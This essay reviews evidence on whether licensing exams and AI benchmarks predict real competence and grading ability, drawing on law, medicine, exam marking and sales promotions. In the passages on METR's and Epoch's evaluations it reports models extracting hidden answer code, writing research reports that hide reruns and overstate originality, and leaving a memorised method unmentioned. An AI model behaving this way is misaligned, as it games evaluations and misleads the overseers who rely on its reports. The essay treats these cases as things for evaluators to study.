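Bar exam scores may predict lawyers' performance only weakly because the exam leaves out most of the job. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman (2024), in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing*, cite a national study that used 50 focus groups of new lawyers and supervisors to identify twelve components of minimum competence, including interacting with clients, doing research and managing a workload. They argue that current bar exams test fewer than half of them.

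California once tried to test the everyday legal skills that exam scores miss. *A better bar exam?*, an article from the Association of American Law Schools, describes how 485 people who sat the July 1980 bar exam spent two more days on simulated legal work. They questioned actors playing clients and witnesses in mock law offices, and some argued a case on camera. Their results could help them pass the bar exam but couldn't count against them.

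Klein (1983), in *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*, reported for the RAND Corporation that the written bar exam and the two-day performance test measured "similar but not identical skills". Candidates who knew the law therefore tended to be better at using it, but some would have passed or failed differently if the practical tasks had counted. Klein compared two tests taken at nearly the same time, so the results don't show which better predicts a lawyer's later work.

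The full exercise was too expensive to repeat on a large scale. California settled for a three-hour written performance test from 1983, and a national version followed in 1997. Grosberg (1996), in *Should We Test for Interpersonal Lawyering Skills?*, defends such tests because candidates must find the relevant facts in a messy file, as lawyers do. According to Grosberg, Klein's later analysis of a trial in several states found that a performance task generally gave a more reliable score than an essay question and measured an ability that the rest of the exam didn't fully capture. The main limitation, which Grosberg concedes, is that writing a plan for advising a client is different from advising one.

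A realistic test can predict worse than an artificial one if it has too few tasks. In Nevada, the performance test was the part of the exam most like legal work, but none of its links with ratings was statistically significant. This may be because the test is short. The national version has only two tasks, compared with 200 multiple-choice questions, so a candidate's score depends heavily on which tasks came up.

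Shultz and Zedeck (2011), in *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, studied the tests and grades used at an earlier stage, when law schools choose students. They had developed the list of 26 skills later used in Nevada by interviewing and surveying lawyers about what made their colleagues effective. About 1,100 graduates of two Californian law schools then took new tests aimed at those skills and gave the researchers access to their academic records. Supervisors and peers rated the graduates' work.

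*Better Predictors of Effective Lawyering*, Shultz and Zedeck's summary for California lawyers, reports that the traditional academic measures were significantly correlated with only eight of the 26 skills, and several of those correlations were negative. For example, people with better grades and scores were rated worse at networking and bringing in business. The new tests were significantly correlated with 24 of the skills.

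This comparison favours the new tests. The law schools had selected these people by their grades and admission scores, so range restriction weakens the correlations of both. Nobody had selected them by the new tests. The graduates also took the new tests while working as lawyers, so experience that law school applicants lack could have improved both their answers and their ratings. The number of significant correlations also doesn't measure their size. Shultz and Zedeck called the research exploratory in their *Final Report* (2009) and asked for a national study to validate it. Range restriction normally weakens a relationship without reversing it, so the negative correlations may still mean that academic ability is of little use for winning clients.

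### Low scores and professional sanctions

Susan Case noted in The Bar Examiner that bar examiners don't claim to test character, which may change after the exam anyway. Critics sometimes argue that bar exam performance doesn't predict whether someone will be an effective or ethical lawyer, and Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) cites the Nevada study to support that claim.

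The Nevada study didn't use disciplinary records, but two studies that did found a link between bar exam results and discipline. *Predictors of Bar Passage* summarises one of them, Anderson and Muller (2019), which found that California lawyers who had done worse on the bar exam were more likely to be disciplined and disbarred, though the exam predicted this only modestly. In Tennessee, lawyers who passed on the second attempt were twice as likely to be disciplined as those who passed on the first. Scott and colleagues object that discipline is a crude measure of competence. American regulators discipline only about one lawyer in 400 each year, the rate differs tenfold between states, and complaints fall mostly on lawyers in solo or small practices. These are good reasons not to treat a clean record as proof of skill, but exam results are still linked to discipline.

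The largest body of evidence comes from British medicine. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked doctors' first-attempt results on two sets of postgraduate exams, one for general practitioners and one for hospital physicians, to the public medical register. It covered between 17,365 and 37,358 doctors, depending on the exam, and counted every sanction, from a warning to removal from the register, between late 2008 and early 2017.

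Between 1.0% and 1.5% of the doctors had received a sanction, and those doctors had scored on average 0.68 standard deviations lower than their colleagues. Each extra standard deviation on an exam went with roughly half the odds of a sanction (odds ratios from 0.50 to 0.56). The relationship with patient deaths in Pennsylvania was far weaker, with an odds ratio of 0.94. An exam has a better chance of predicting sanctions because they are judgments about the doctor, while a patient's death depends mostly on the illness.

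In the study, doctors near the very bottom of the scores were about twelve times as likely to be sanctioned as doctors near the very top. Its statistical model for the general practitioners' knowledge test implies a sanction risk of about 4.1% for a doctor scoring two standard deviations below average and 0.4% for a doctor scoring two standard deviations above. So even among doctors with very low scores, about 96% were not sanctioned during the study period.

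Such a score would be a poor filter. Suppose a regulator had barred the lowest-scoring tenth of the 27,561 doctors who took the knowledge test. If scores follow bell curves, this would have excluded about 2,760 doctors, of whom only about 130 were sanctioned, and missed about 290 of the 423 sanctioned doctors.

The logarithm of the odds fell in a straight line from the lowest scores to the highest, so extra marks went with lower risk even among top scorers, and a few very weak doctors can't account for the pattern. This goes beyond Michael Kane's cautious claim that licensing exams identify people who lack the necessary minimum. In absolute terms, though, most of the benefit is among low scorers. Moving from two standard deviations below average to one below lowers the risk from 4.1% to 2.3%, while moving from one above to two above lowers it only from 0.7% to 0.4%.

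Foreign-trained and ethnic minority doctors score lower on these exams and also attract more complaints, which could have explained the association. The researchers therefore compared doctors with others of the same sex and of similar training and ethnicity. This only narrowed the gap in scores from 0.68 to 0.49 standard deviations. The stress of an investigation does not explain the low scores either, because doctors who took the general practitioners' knowledge test at least two years before a sanction scored lower than those who took it at least two years afterwards.

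It is less clear that the exams predict misconduct. British regulators can act against doctors for dishonesty or crime, but also for incompetence, ill health or poor English, and the register doesn't record the reason. Some of these doctors may have received sanctions because they didn't know enough medicine, which a knowledge test should predict. The researchers favour the explanation that conscientious people both study hard and behave well. Both explanations could be true, and the data can't distinguish between them.

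### Evidence about conduct itself

Schools often have some direct evidence of how students behave. In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (2005), Maxine Papadakis and colleagues compared 235 American doctors disciplined by state boards with 469 graduates of the same schools who had not been disciplined. Doctors whose student files recorded unprofessional behaviour had three times the odds of later discipline. If the links were causal, that behaviour would account for 26% of the disciplinary cases, compared with 7% for poor grades in the first two years and 1% for low admission test scores. Records of past conduct contained information that academic results mostly lacked, but they were far from a reliable forecast, and the researchers could study only behaviour that somebody had written down.

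Exams can also sample behaviour directly. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 Canadian doctors who had taken a clinical skills exam that scored how they communicated with patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38% more complaints that regulators upheld or otherwise kept on file, or about 1.2 more per 100 doctors each year. The communication score still predicted complaints after the researchers adjusted for written exam results. In the British study, written and clinical exam scores both predicted sanctions when analysed together, but scores on the clinical exams, in which doctors deal with real patients or actors, predicted them better.

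In *Can Ethics Be Taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) studied a 2010 change to an exam for American investment advisers that cut the share of questions on rules and ethics and added technical material. Advisers who had passed the older version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct than colleagues at the same firm, in the same place and year, who had passed the newer one. The study compares people who passed different exams rather than people with different scores. The older exam probably reduced misconduct by making candidates study the rules and think about what conduct was acceptable.

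### Sampling the right thing, and enough of it

Exam scores often best predict the kind of behaviour that the exam sampled. In Quebec, doctors' drug knowledge predicted their prescribing, and in the 2007 study communication scores predicted complaints. Nevada's ethics essay is an exception, since its scores had no significant link with any group's ratings. But one essay is a very small sample, and describing the right course of action is easier than taking it when a client or an employer wants something else.

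The British knowledge tests are a more serious exception, because they predicted sanctions without testing behaviour. Scores can therefore predict more than what the exam covered. They can also reflect the traits that helped someone earn them, such as diligence, though less well than observing those traits directly.

This is a reason to check what a benchmark tested before using its rankings to choose an AI judge. A mathematics benchmark tests how well a model finds answers, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the model marks them. The British result gives some reason to hope that such evidence is useful, but that depends on why the exams predicted which doctors got into trouble. If low-scoring doctors got into trouble because they knew too little, a model that knows more should also make fewer mistakes of that kind. If high scores instead showed that doctors had studied conscientiously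 for years, a model's high scores need not show anything similar, because it acquired its knowledge in another way.

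## Whether a score means the same for a model as for a person

Licensing exams can predict more than they test because people who have the tested abilities usually have other, untested ones too. Someone who has learned enough medicine to pass the USMLE has also spent years around patients and teachers, and can follow an instruction or notice when a story is inconsistent. A model can learn the same medicine from text but lack some of those other abilities. In that case, what a score predicts about a person would be a poor guide to what it predicts about a model.

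### Equal scores, unequal abilities

A test has measurement invariance when test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. If *X* is the score, *A* the ability and *G* the group, this means that

P(*X* | *A*, *G*) = P(*X* | *A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of a score given the ability. A mathematics test full of long word problems fails this condition if some of the class are still learning English, because they lose marks for their English as well as their mathematics. Single questions can fail it too. Test designers speak of differential item functioning when a question is harder for one group than for another at equal ability.

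A test can meet this condition and still mislead people about a model. Suppose the quality of a doctor's work is the mean of medical knowledge and skill at questioning patients, each measured in standard deviations from the average doctor. The exam measures knowledge perfectly, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5 among doctors. Doctors who score 2 on knowledge will then average about 1 on questioning, so their work will average about 1.5. A model with the same knowledge might score −2 on questioning, which would put its work at 0. The exam measures knowledge correctly for both the doctors and the model. The error is in using a correlation found among people to infer the model's skill at questioning.

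### What can distort a model's score

Training exposure occurs when a model's training data contain the test questions, close copies of them, or the answers. The score then partly measures recall and overstates how well the model would do on new questions. Developers can also train a model towards a particular benchmark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. People also cram for tests, but a model may have trained on nearly every practice question on the internet, far more than any law student has read.

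Models can also gain marks by cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates models before release, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one software task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

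Test conditions can hide ability too. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an ARC test that requires a series of actions. The official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from its context. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Human test-takers keep their own memories, so examiners don't have to decide how much they can remember from earlier questions.

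### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known professional exam result for a model is the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the Uniform Bar Exam. In March 2023, ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that the model had scored 297, well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

GPT-4's reported percentile on the bar exam was too high. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, points out that the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and a figure near 90 matches charts from February sittings in Illinois. Most February candidates have already failed in July, so they are easier to beat. Against July candidates, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile. Martínez then used national averages, and assumed that scores follow a bell curve, to estimate that it was at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates.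 Among those who passed, it was at the 45th or the 48th (the paper gives both).

This is now dated, since GPT-4 is more than three years old and recent models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But Martínez's other observations are about what such a score means, so they still apply when scores improve. The exam is closed-book for people, but a model retains so much of the relevant text from training that it effectively takes the exam with the books open. A closed-book exam rewards people for having studied and understood a subject well enough to remember it. Recall is much easier for a model, so the same score is weaker evidence of understanding.

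GPT-4's scores were also oddly uneven. Compared with people who passed the bar exam, it was at the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice half and the 15th on the written half, and Martínez doubts that the written half was graded properly. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 beat its predecessor, GPT-3.5, by 80 percentile points on the bar exam, 40 on the law school admission test and none on a graduate admission test of writing. Percentiles overstate some gains and understate others, and the 80 is inflated. Even so, a person who went from near the bottom of the bar exam to well above the middle would probably also have become a better writer.

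### Medical knowledge in conversation

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with medical knowledge can help the general public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to consult one of three models or to use their normal methods at home, mostly internet searches.

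Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
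|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Doctors are trained to ask for missing information. Some of the loss also came from the models' replies and how users interpreted them. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions, only about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other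 to lie down in a dark room.

Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, but the margins of error in conversation, about six points either way, are too wide to draw much from this ranking. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 exam-style questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

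That comparison is weaker evidence against exams than it looks. It has 30 data points, one for each model in each scenario, so it mostly tests whether users did better on the topics where the models scored well. With only three models, it can't establish whether a higher-scoring model is generally more helpful. The study also included no doctors, so it doesn't show how much better a person with the same exam score would have done. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that the people using them will benefit.

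An AI judge is usually in a better position than these models were, because it receives the complete question and the candidate's complete answer in writing. This resembles the test setup in which the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. The same problem arises when the judge has to notice that information is missing, or when a person has to act on its explanation.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with a model playing the patient, which bears more directly on AI judges. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and had difficulty with different scenarios. A developer who had tested the system only on simulated patients would have thought it much safer than it was.

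### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Bean and colleagues could compare exam questions with a real use because they tested both, but most people who consult a benchmark have only its name and score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined how well 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences addressed construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The review warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading, and it includes a checklist for people designing new benchmarks.

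Evaluators can check some of this using scores alone. Two tests of the same ability should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should correlate less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks. If a reasoning benchmark correlated as closely with tests of medical knowledge as with other reasoning tests, the fact that a judge's job requires reasoning would be little reason to choose one by its score on that benchmark.

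Benchmarks can also have simpler defects. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to decide on the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The sample is small, and Epoch may not have chosen it to be representative.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Law exams don't test counting, because anyone who can analyse a contract can count. The order of difficulty is different for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a photograph and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers, all at Google, tested 18 models on them.

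The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. The lowest consistent score among twelve models the paper singles out was 18.6%.

Some of that fall would happen even if errors were random, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The benchmark also can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it was built from known failures. An original question was included only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure looked absurd to a reviewer. The best models now get nearly all of these questions right at least once.

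Still, questions like these are a clear case of differential item functioning. They are much harder for a model that can do advanced mathematics than for a person who can, so a high mathematics score doesn't show that a model can answer them. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is reassuring about judges that read only text but a reason for caution about any that grade charts, scans or screenshots. Consistency is important for every judge, because if its verdict changes when a candidate rewords an answer, its ranking depends partly on the wording.

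### Inventing a training method

Exam questions, unlike research questions, have answers that somebody already knows. The makers of *Humanity's Last Exam* say that high accuracy on it would demonstrate expert performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions" (quoted in University of Sydney, 2026). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt by Epoch AI to measure performance on research.

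Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to each invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch accounted for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

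Both models then wrote reports that overstated their results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept good results, which can make luck look like progress. Even if a method doesn't help, the best of ten runs will, on average, score about one and a half standard deviations above the method's average across runs. Both models noted in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate the scores, but Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the methods as more original than they were.

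The same task provided an example of training exposure. Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attributed its score mostly to memorisation. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that models had become much better at inventing training methods.

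The test is hard, because SDPO is a published success that most human researchers with the same computing budget presumably wouldn't match either. Epoch has used only one human invention for comparison so far. The misleading reports are more worrying than the low scores, since a failed experiment does little harm if its author describes it accurately. Epoch's staff had to check every result themselves. An AI judge that graded the research from the reports alone would have had little chance of discovering the reruns.

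Epoch found a milder gap on its own office work. Hong and colleagues gave six models eleven tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Newer models did not close the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability.

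### Achievements outside the tests

High scores do reflect some real ability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of *FrontierMath* after it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues begin their paper on elementary failures by listing recent successes. These include formally verified progress, made with AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a proof checker.

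A model that finds a new proof can't have seen it in training, and a proof checker rules out lenient grading because it accepts only steps that follow logically. In mathematics, at least, the premise that scores measure a real ability is about as secure as it could be.

Abilities also go together among models, much as they do among people. The close correlations that Subramanian found between leaderboard scores and judging accuracy are evidence of this. These correlations are a better guide to choosing a model than any human exam record, because they describe how abilities vary from one model to another. They are less useful for choosing between models with similar scores. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Epoch's index when it came out, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering.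 Someone who cared only about code would have been wrong to pick the overall leader.

Proving a theorem also requires less consistency than grading, because one success is enough. If a system finds a valid proof on only 1% of its tries, and a checker discards the failures, 300 independent tries will produce at least one valid proof about 95% of the time. A judge that works without a checker has to be right on nearly every verdict, because nobody discards its mistakes. Proving a famous theorem is therefore strong evidence of what a model can do at its best, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it gives routine answers.

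A model with high test scores may still lack abilities that a judge needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. A judge needs to know that to decide whether an answer is helpful, as the *Arena-Hard* instructions require. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more enthusiastic about Anthropic's latest model, saying that it often works at the level of a human expert, but adds that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. These are two commentators' impressions rather than measurements, but if they are right, the gaps will also be harder to find with a test.

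The correlations among models could weaken as well. Schooling gives most people a similar grounding before they specialise, so a strong mathematician can nearly always read a paragraph and explain its purpose. Developers choose what to train each new model on, and they can raise its mathematics scores without improving how well it understands ordinary requests. A correlation between test scores and grading ability in this year's models may not hold for next year's, so researchers will have to measure it again.

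## Whether skilled people make good graders and supervisors

The third premise of the argument for trusting high scorers is that being able to do a task makes one able to judge how well others do it. Employers and exam boards have long assumed the same about people. Firms promote their best salespeople to run sales teams, hospitals ask practising doctors to rate trainees, and many countries have teachers mark national exams. Researchers have studied all three practices, and their results are a useful guide to what equivalent experiments on models might show.

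### Doing the work and judging it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language and ideas without the ability to do the work, acquired by spending a long time among practitioners. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australian parliamentarians, give the example of a music teacher who can teach an instrument without being able to play it.

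Collins and Evans call the ability to judge other people's expertise meta-expertise. One form, technical connoisseurship, comes from experience of judging a skill rather than practising it. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their book, gives the example of an architect who can recommend tiles without ever having laid any. Another form, downward discrimination, is the ability to judge people who know less than you do. It works in only one direction. A chess master can tell from a few moves which of two beginners is stronger, but a beginner can't do the same with two masters.

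On this account, the third premise is partly right. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) holds that contributory experts, who can do the work, are also interactional experts. They should therefore understand the work well enough to judge less skilled people. But people who can't do the work may also judge it well, and ranking potential graders by skill could overlook them.

Peer reviewers are graders, and Collins and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly where reviewers belong in the classification, because reviewers mainly need interactional expertise but clearly contribute to the field. They also separate the ability to judge from the authority to do so. They can imagine someone with no practical expertise contributing creditably to a specialist scientific committee, but think that in many circumstances this person shouldn't have the power that goes with a professional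 scientist's responsibility.

### Credentials and track records

Someone who can't judge an expert's work directly has to rely on other evidence. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) is a philosophy paper about how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. It lists five sources of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, appraisals by other experts (including formal credentials), signs of bias, and each expert's track record.

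Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. A certifying body awards a credential to trainees who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental, so the credential is only as reliable as that body's judgment. A track record is evidence of how often an expert has been right. Goldman thinks it may be the best evidence a layperson can get, but it is hard for laypeople to use, because someone who could tell which past answers were right would have little need for the expert.

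The solution is that some questions become easier to answer with time. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, it may take an expert to predict that a piece of code will fail, but everyone who uses it will notice when it does.

A track record applies to a particular task, so a model that has solved thousands of problems correctly has a track record as a solver. For grading, those results are closer to a credential, because they show that the model agrees with the people who wrote the answer key but don't show how often it has judged someone else's answer correctly.

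Agreement among experts can be worth much less than it seems. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts each believing it. In Goldman's analysis, which uses Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is true after both experts endorse it are

odds = prior odds × [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a claim is as likely to be true as false. One endorsement raises the odds that the claim is true to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If a second expert judges independently and also endorses it, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert copies the first, they will endorse the claim whether it is true or false, so the probability stays at 80%. An endorsement also adds no evidence if it comes from someone who endorses only 40% of the claims the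 first expert endorses, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims.

Credentials also reveal little about bias. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may fund trials of more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap. But researchers in both groups presumably had similar qualifications, so a reader could not have detected any bias from qualifications alone.

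### Who marks exams accurately

Exam marking is a good way to test whether skill makes people better graders, because many markers can grade the same answers. For *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?* (2006), Royal-Dawson and Baird recruited 57 people to mark the same 98 English papers from a 2003 national test of 13- and 14-year-olds in England. All the markers had English degrees and the usual two days of training, but they differed in how much teaching and marking they had done. The researchers compared their marks with the gold labels, which were the marks given by the chief marker, the test's most experienced examiner.

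| | English graduates | Trainee teachers | Teachers | Experienced markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of markers | 17 | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| Correlation with chief marker, whole test | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation, Shakespeare reading task | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Correlation, Shakespeare writing task | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Average difference from chief marker, out of 100 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
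| Pupils given the same level as by chief marker | 59% | 61% | 63% | 59% |

On the two Shakespeare tasks, experienced markers put the pupils in an order significantly closer to the chief marker's than graduates who had never taught did. The two groups did not differ significantly on the rest of the test, which had short reading questions and a longer piece of writing. They also did not differ significantly in how far their marks were from the chief marker's, or in how often they agreed with the chief marker on which of the test's six levels a pupil had reached.

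These measures can disagree because a correlation takes no account of how strict a marker is. A marker who gave every pupil ten marks fewer than the chief marker did would correlate perfectly with the chief marker and still put many pupils at the wrong level. High correlations can therefore mislead. The experienced markers' average correlation was 0.92, but they gave about four pupils in ten a different level from the chief marker. Royal-Dawson and Baird cite an earlier analysis in which even a correlation of 0.98 left up to 15% of candidates with a different grade.

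With only nine experienced markers, the experiment could have missed modest differences between the groups. The markers also knew that their marks wouldn't affect any pupil, so they may have taken less care than usual. Because everyone had studied English at university, the results don't show whether knowledge of the subject matters.

Meadows and Billington's *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* included people without that knowledge. The markers were 97 examiners for GCSE English (an exam that pupils in England take at about 16), 81 trainee English teachers, 99 undergraduates studying English and 82 studying other subjects. Between them, they marked 199 extracts from exam papers. Overall, the four groups were equally accurate, though the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. England's Qualifications and Curriculum Authority concluded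 in *Research into marking quality* (2009) that this study gave no good reason to consider examiners' backgrounds when recruiting them, but it continued to give priority to qualified teachers for one of its tests.

Research on other subjects has found similar results. In studies that Royal-Dawson and Baird review, people without specialist knowledge marked selected chemistry questions reliably and made very few errors on a French listening paper. In *Who should mark our science exams?*, an analysis for the English exam board AQA, Pointer found that GCSE science markers seemed equally well suited to marking biology, chemistry and physics.

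Whether a marker needs expertise seems to depend mostly on the question. When a mark scheme can list every acceptable answer, a careful person with no knowledge of the subject can apply it, and sometimes a machine can too. Essays need someone who knows the subject, because no mark scheme can foresee everything a pupil might reasonably write. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggest that teachers are needed only where the mark scheme is vague and the question also depends heavily on what the class was taught, which may be why teachers did better on Shakespeare. *Towards a new model of marking accuracy*, an investigation of an international biology exam, likewise treats accuracy as depending on both how demanding the marking is and the marker's background, including general education, subject knowledge, teaching and marking experience, and training.

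The undergraduates were marking the work of school pupils, so they had probably all mastered most of what the exam tested. They were discriminating downward, among work well below their own level, and more skill may have made little difference. The result therefore doesn't show that graders can do without understanding what they grade. The markers also had a mark scheme, so they could rely on the judgment of the experts who wrote it. An AI judge that compares answers with an official solution has the same help. But an AI judge that has to decide for itself whether a new proof or research plan is any good is doing something none of these markers had to do.

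### Skilled doctors and strict ratings

Doctors who rate trainees rely more on their own understanding, because no mark scheme can list everything a trainee might do with a patient. In *What drives faculty ratings of residents' clinical skills?* (2010), Kogan, Hess and colleagues asked whether doctors' own skills affect the ratings they give. Forty-four doctors who taught internal medicine each saw eight actors trained to play patients, and the researchers scored the doctors' performance. The doctors then watched four videos of scripted trainees seeing other actors, and rated the trainees on a standard form for observed consultations.

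Since all the raters watched the same videos, differences in the ratings must have come from the raters. Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010) predicted in a conference abstract that doctors with better clinical skills would be stricter, and the results support this prediction. *Article review* (2011), a post on the medical education blog Little White Coats, reports a correlation of −0.36 for one of the comparisons and concludes that ratings depend on the rater's own clinical skills.

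This correlation of −0.36 is evidence of a link between doing and judging, and it is stronger than most of the relationships between exam scores and later practice. It is still modest, accounting for about 13% of the variation in ratings. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.59 to −0.07 if it is an ordinary correlation across all 44 doctors.

The more serious difficulty is that stricter ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. If doctors generally rate trainees too kindly, the stricter raters will tend to be more accurate, and the more skilled ones may have noticed mistakes that their colleagues missed. That is plausible, given how generous supervisors were in Indonesia and Nevada. But a skilled doctor might also expect a trainee to perform like a specialist, and mark down work that is perfectly safe. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what rating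 each trainee deserved, which the correlation doesn't show.

Hospitals could still act on the finding without knowing which doctor is right. If a trainee's rating depends partly on who is watching, the simplest remedy is to have several doctors rate each trainee.

### Promoting the best salespeople

Firms face a similar problem when they choose managers. According to the Peter Principle, they promote people for being good at their current jobs and neglect whether they would be good at the next one. Benson, Li and Shue tested this in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), using records from 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011 that covered 38,843 sales workers, of whom 1,553 became managers.

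A salesperson who sold twice as much as colleagues at the same firm was 32% more likely to be promoted in any given month. Having the best sales on the team raised the chance further.

Benson and colleagues measured how good the new managers were by comparing the same worker's sales under different managers, so a manager got no credit for inheriting a strong team. If one new manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, the better seller's subordinates each sold about 6.1% less. For a typical team of five, the loss was nearly a third of one worker's sales.

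The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a loss of about 12% to no difference. Past sales explained less than 2% of the variation in how well managers did. The estimated loss was slightly larger, at about 7%, among managers whose new subordinates had not been their teammates.

The way a firm chooses whom to promote could also produce this pattern, even if selling well does no harm to management. Suppose that of 100 salespeople, 25 sell well and would manage well, 25 only sell well, 25 would only manage well, and 25 have neither ability. The firm promotes everyone except the last group. Of the 50 good sellers promoted, half will manage well, compared with all 25 of the poor sellers, who were promoted only because they would manage well. Good sellers therefore look like worse managers among the people promoted, even though the two abilities are unrelated among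 all 100.

Benson and colleagues dealt with this problem by looking at borderline cases, people who became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. If firms wanted only the best managers, the good sellers in this group should have managed as well as the poor sellers. The good sellers did worse, which implies that firms were lowering the bar for top salespeople. The researchers estimate that promoting people purely for their expected ability to manage would have made the average manager about 30% better, measured by what they added to their subordinates' sales.

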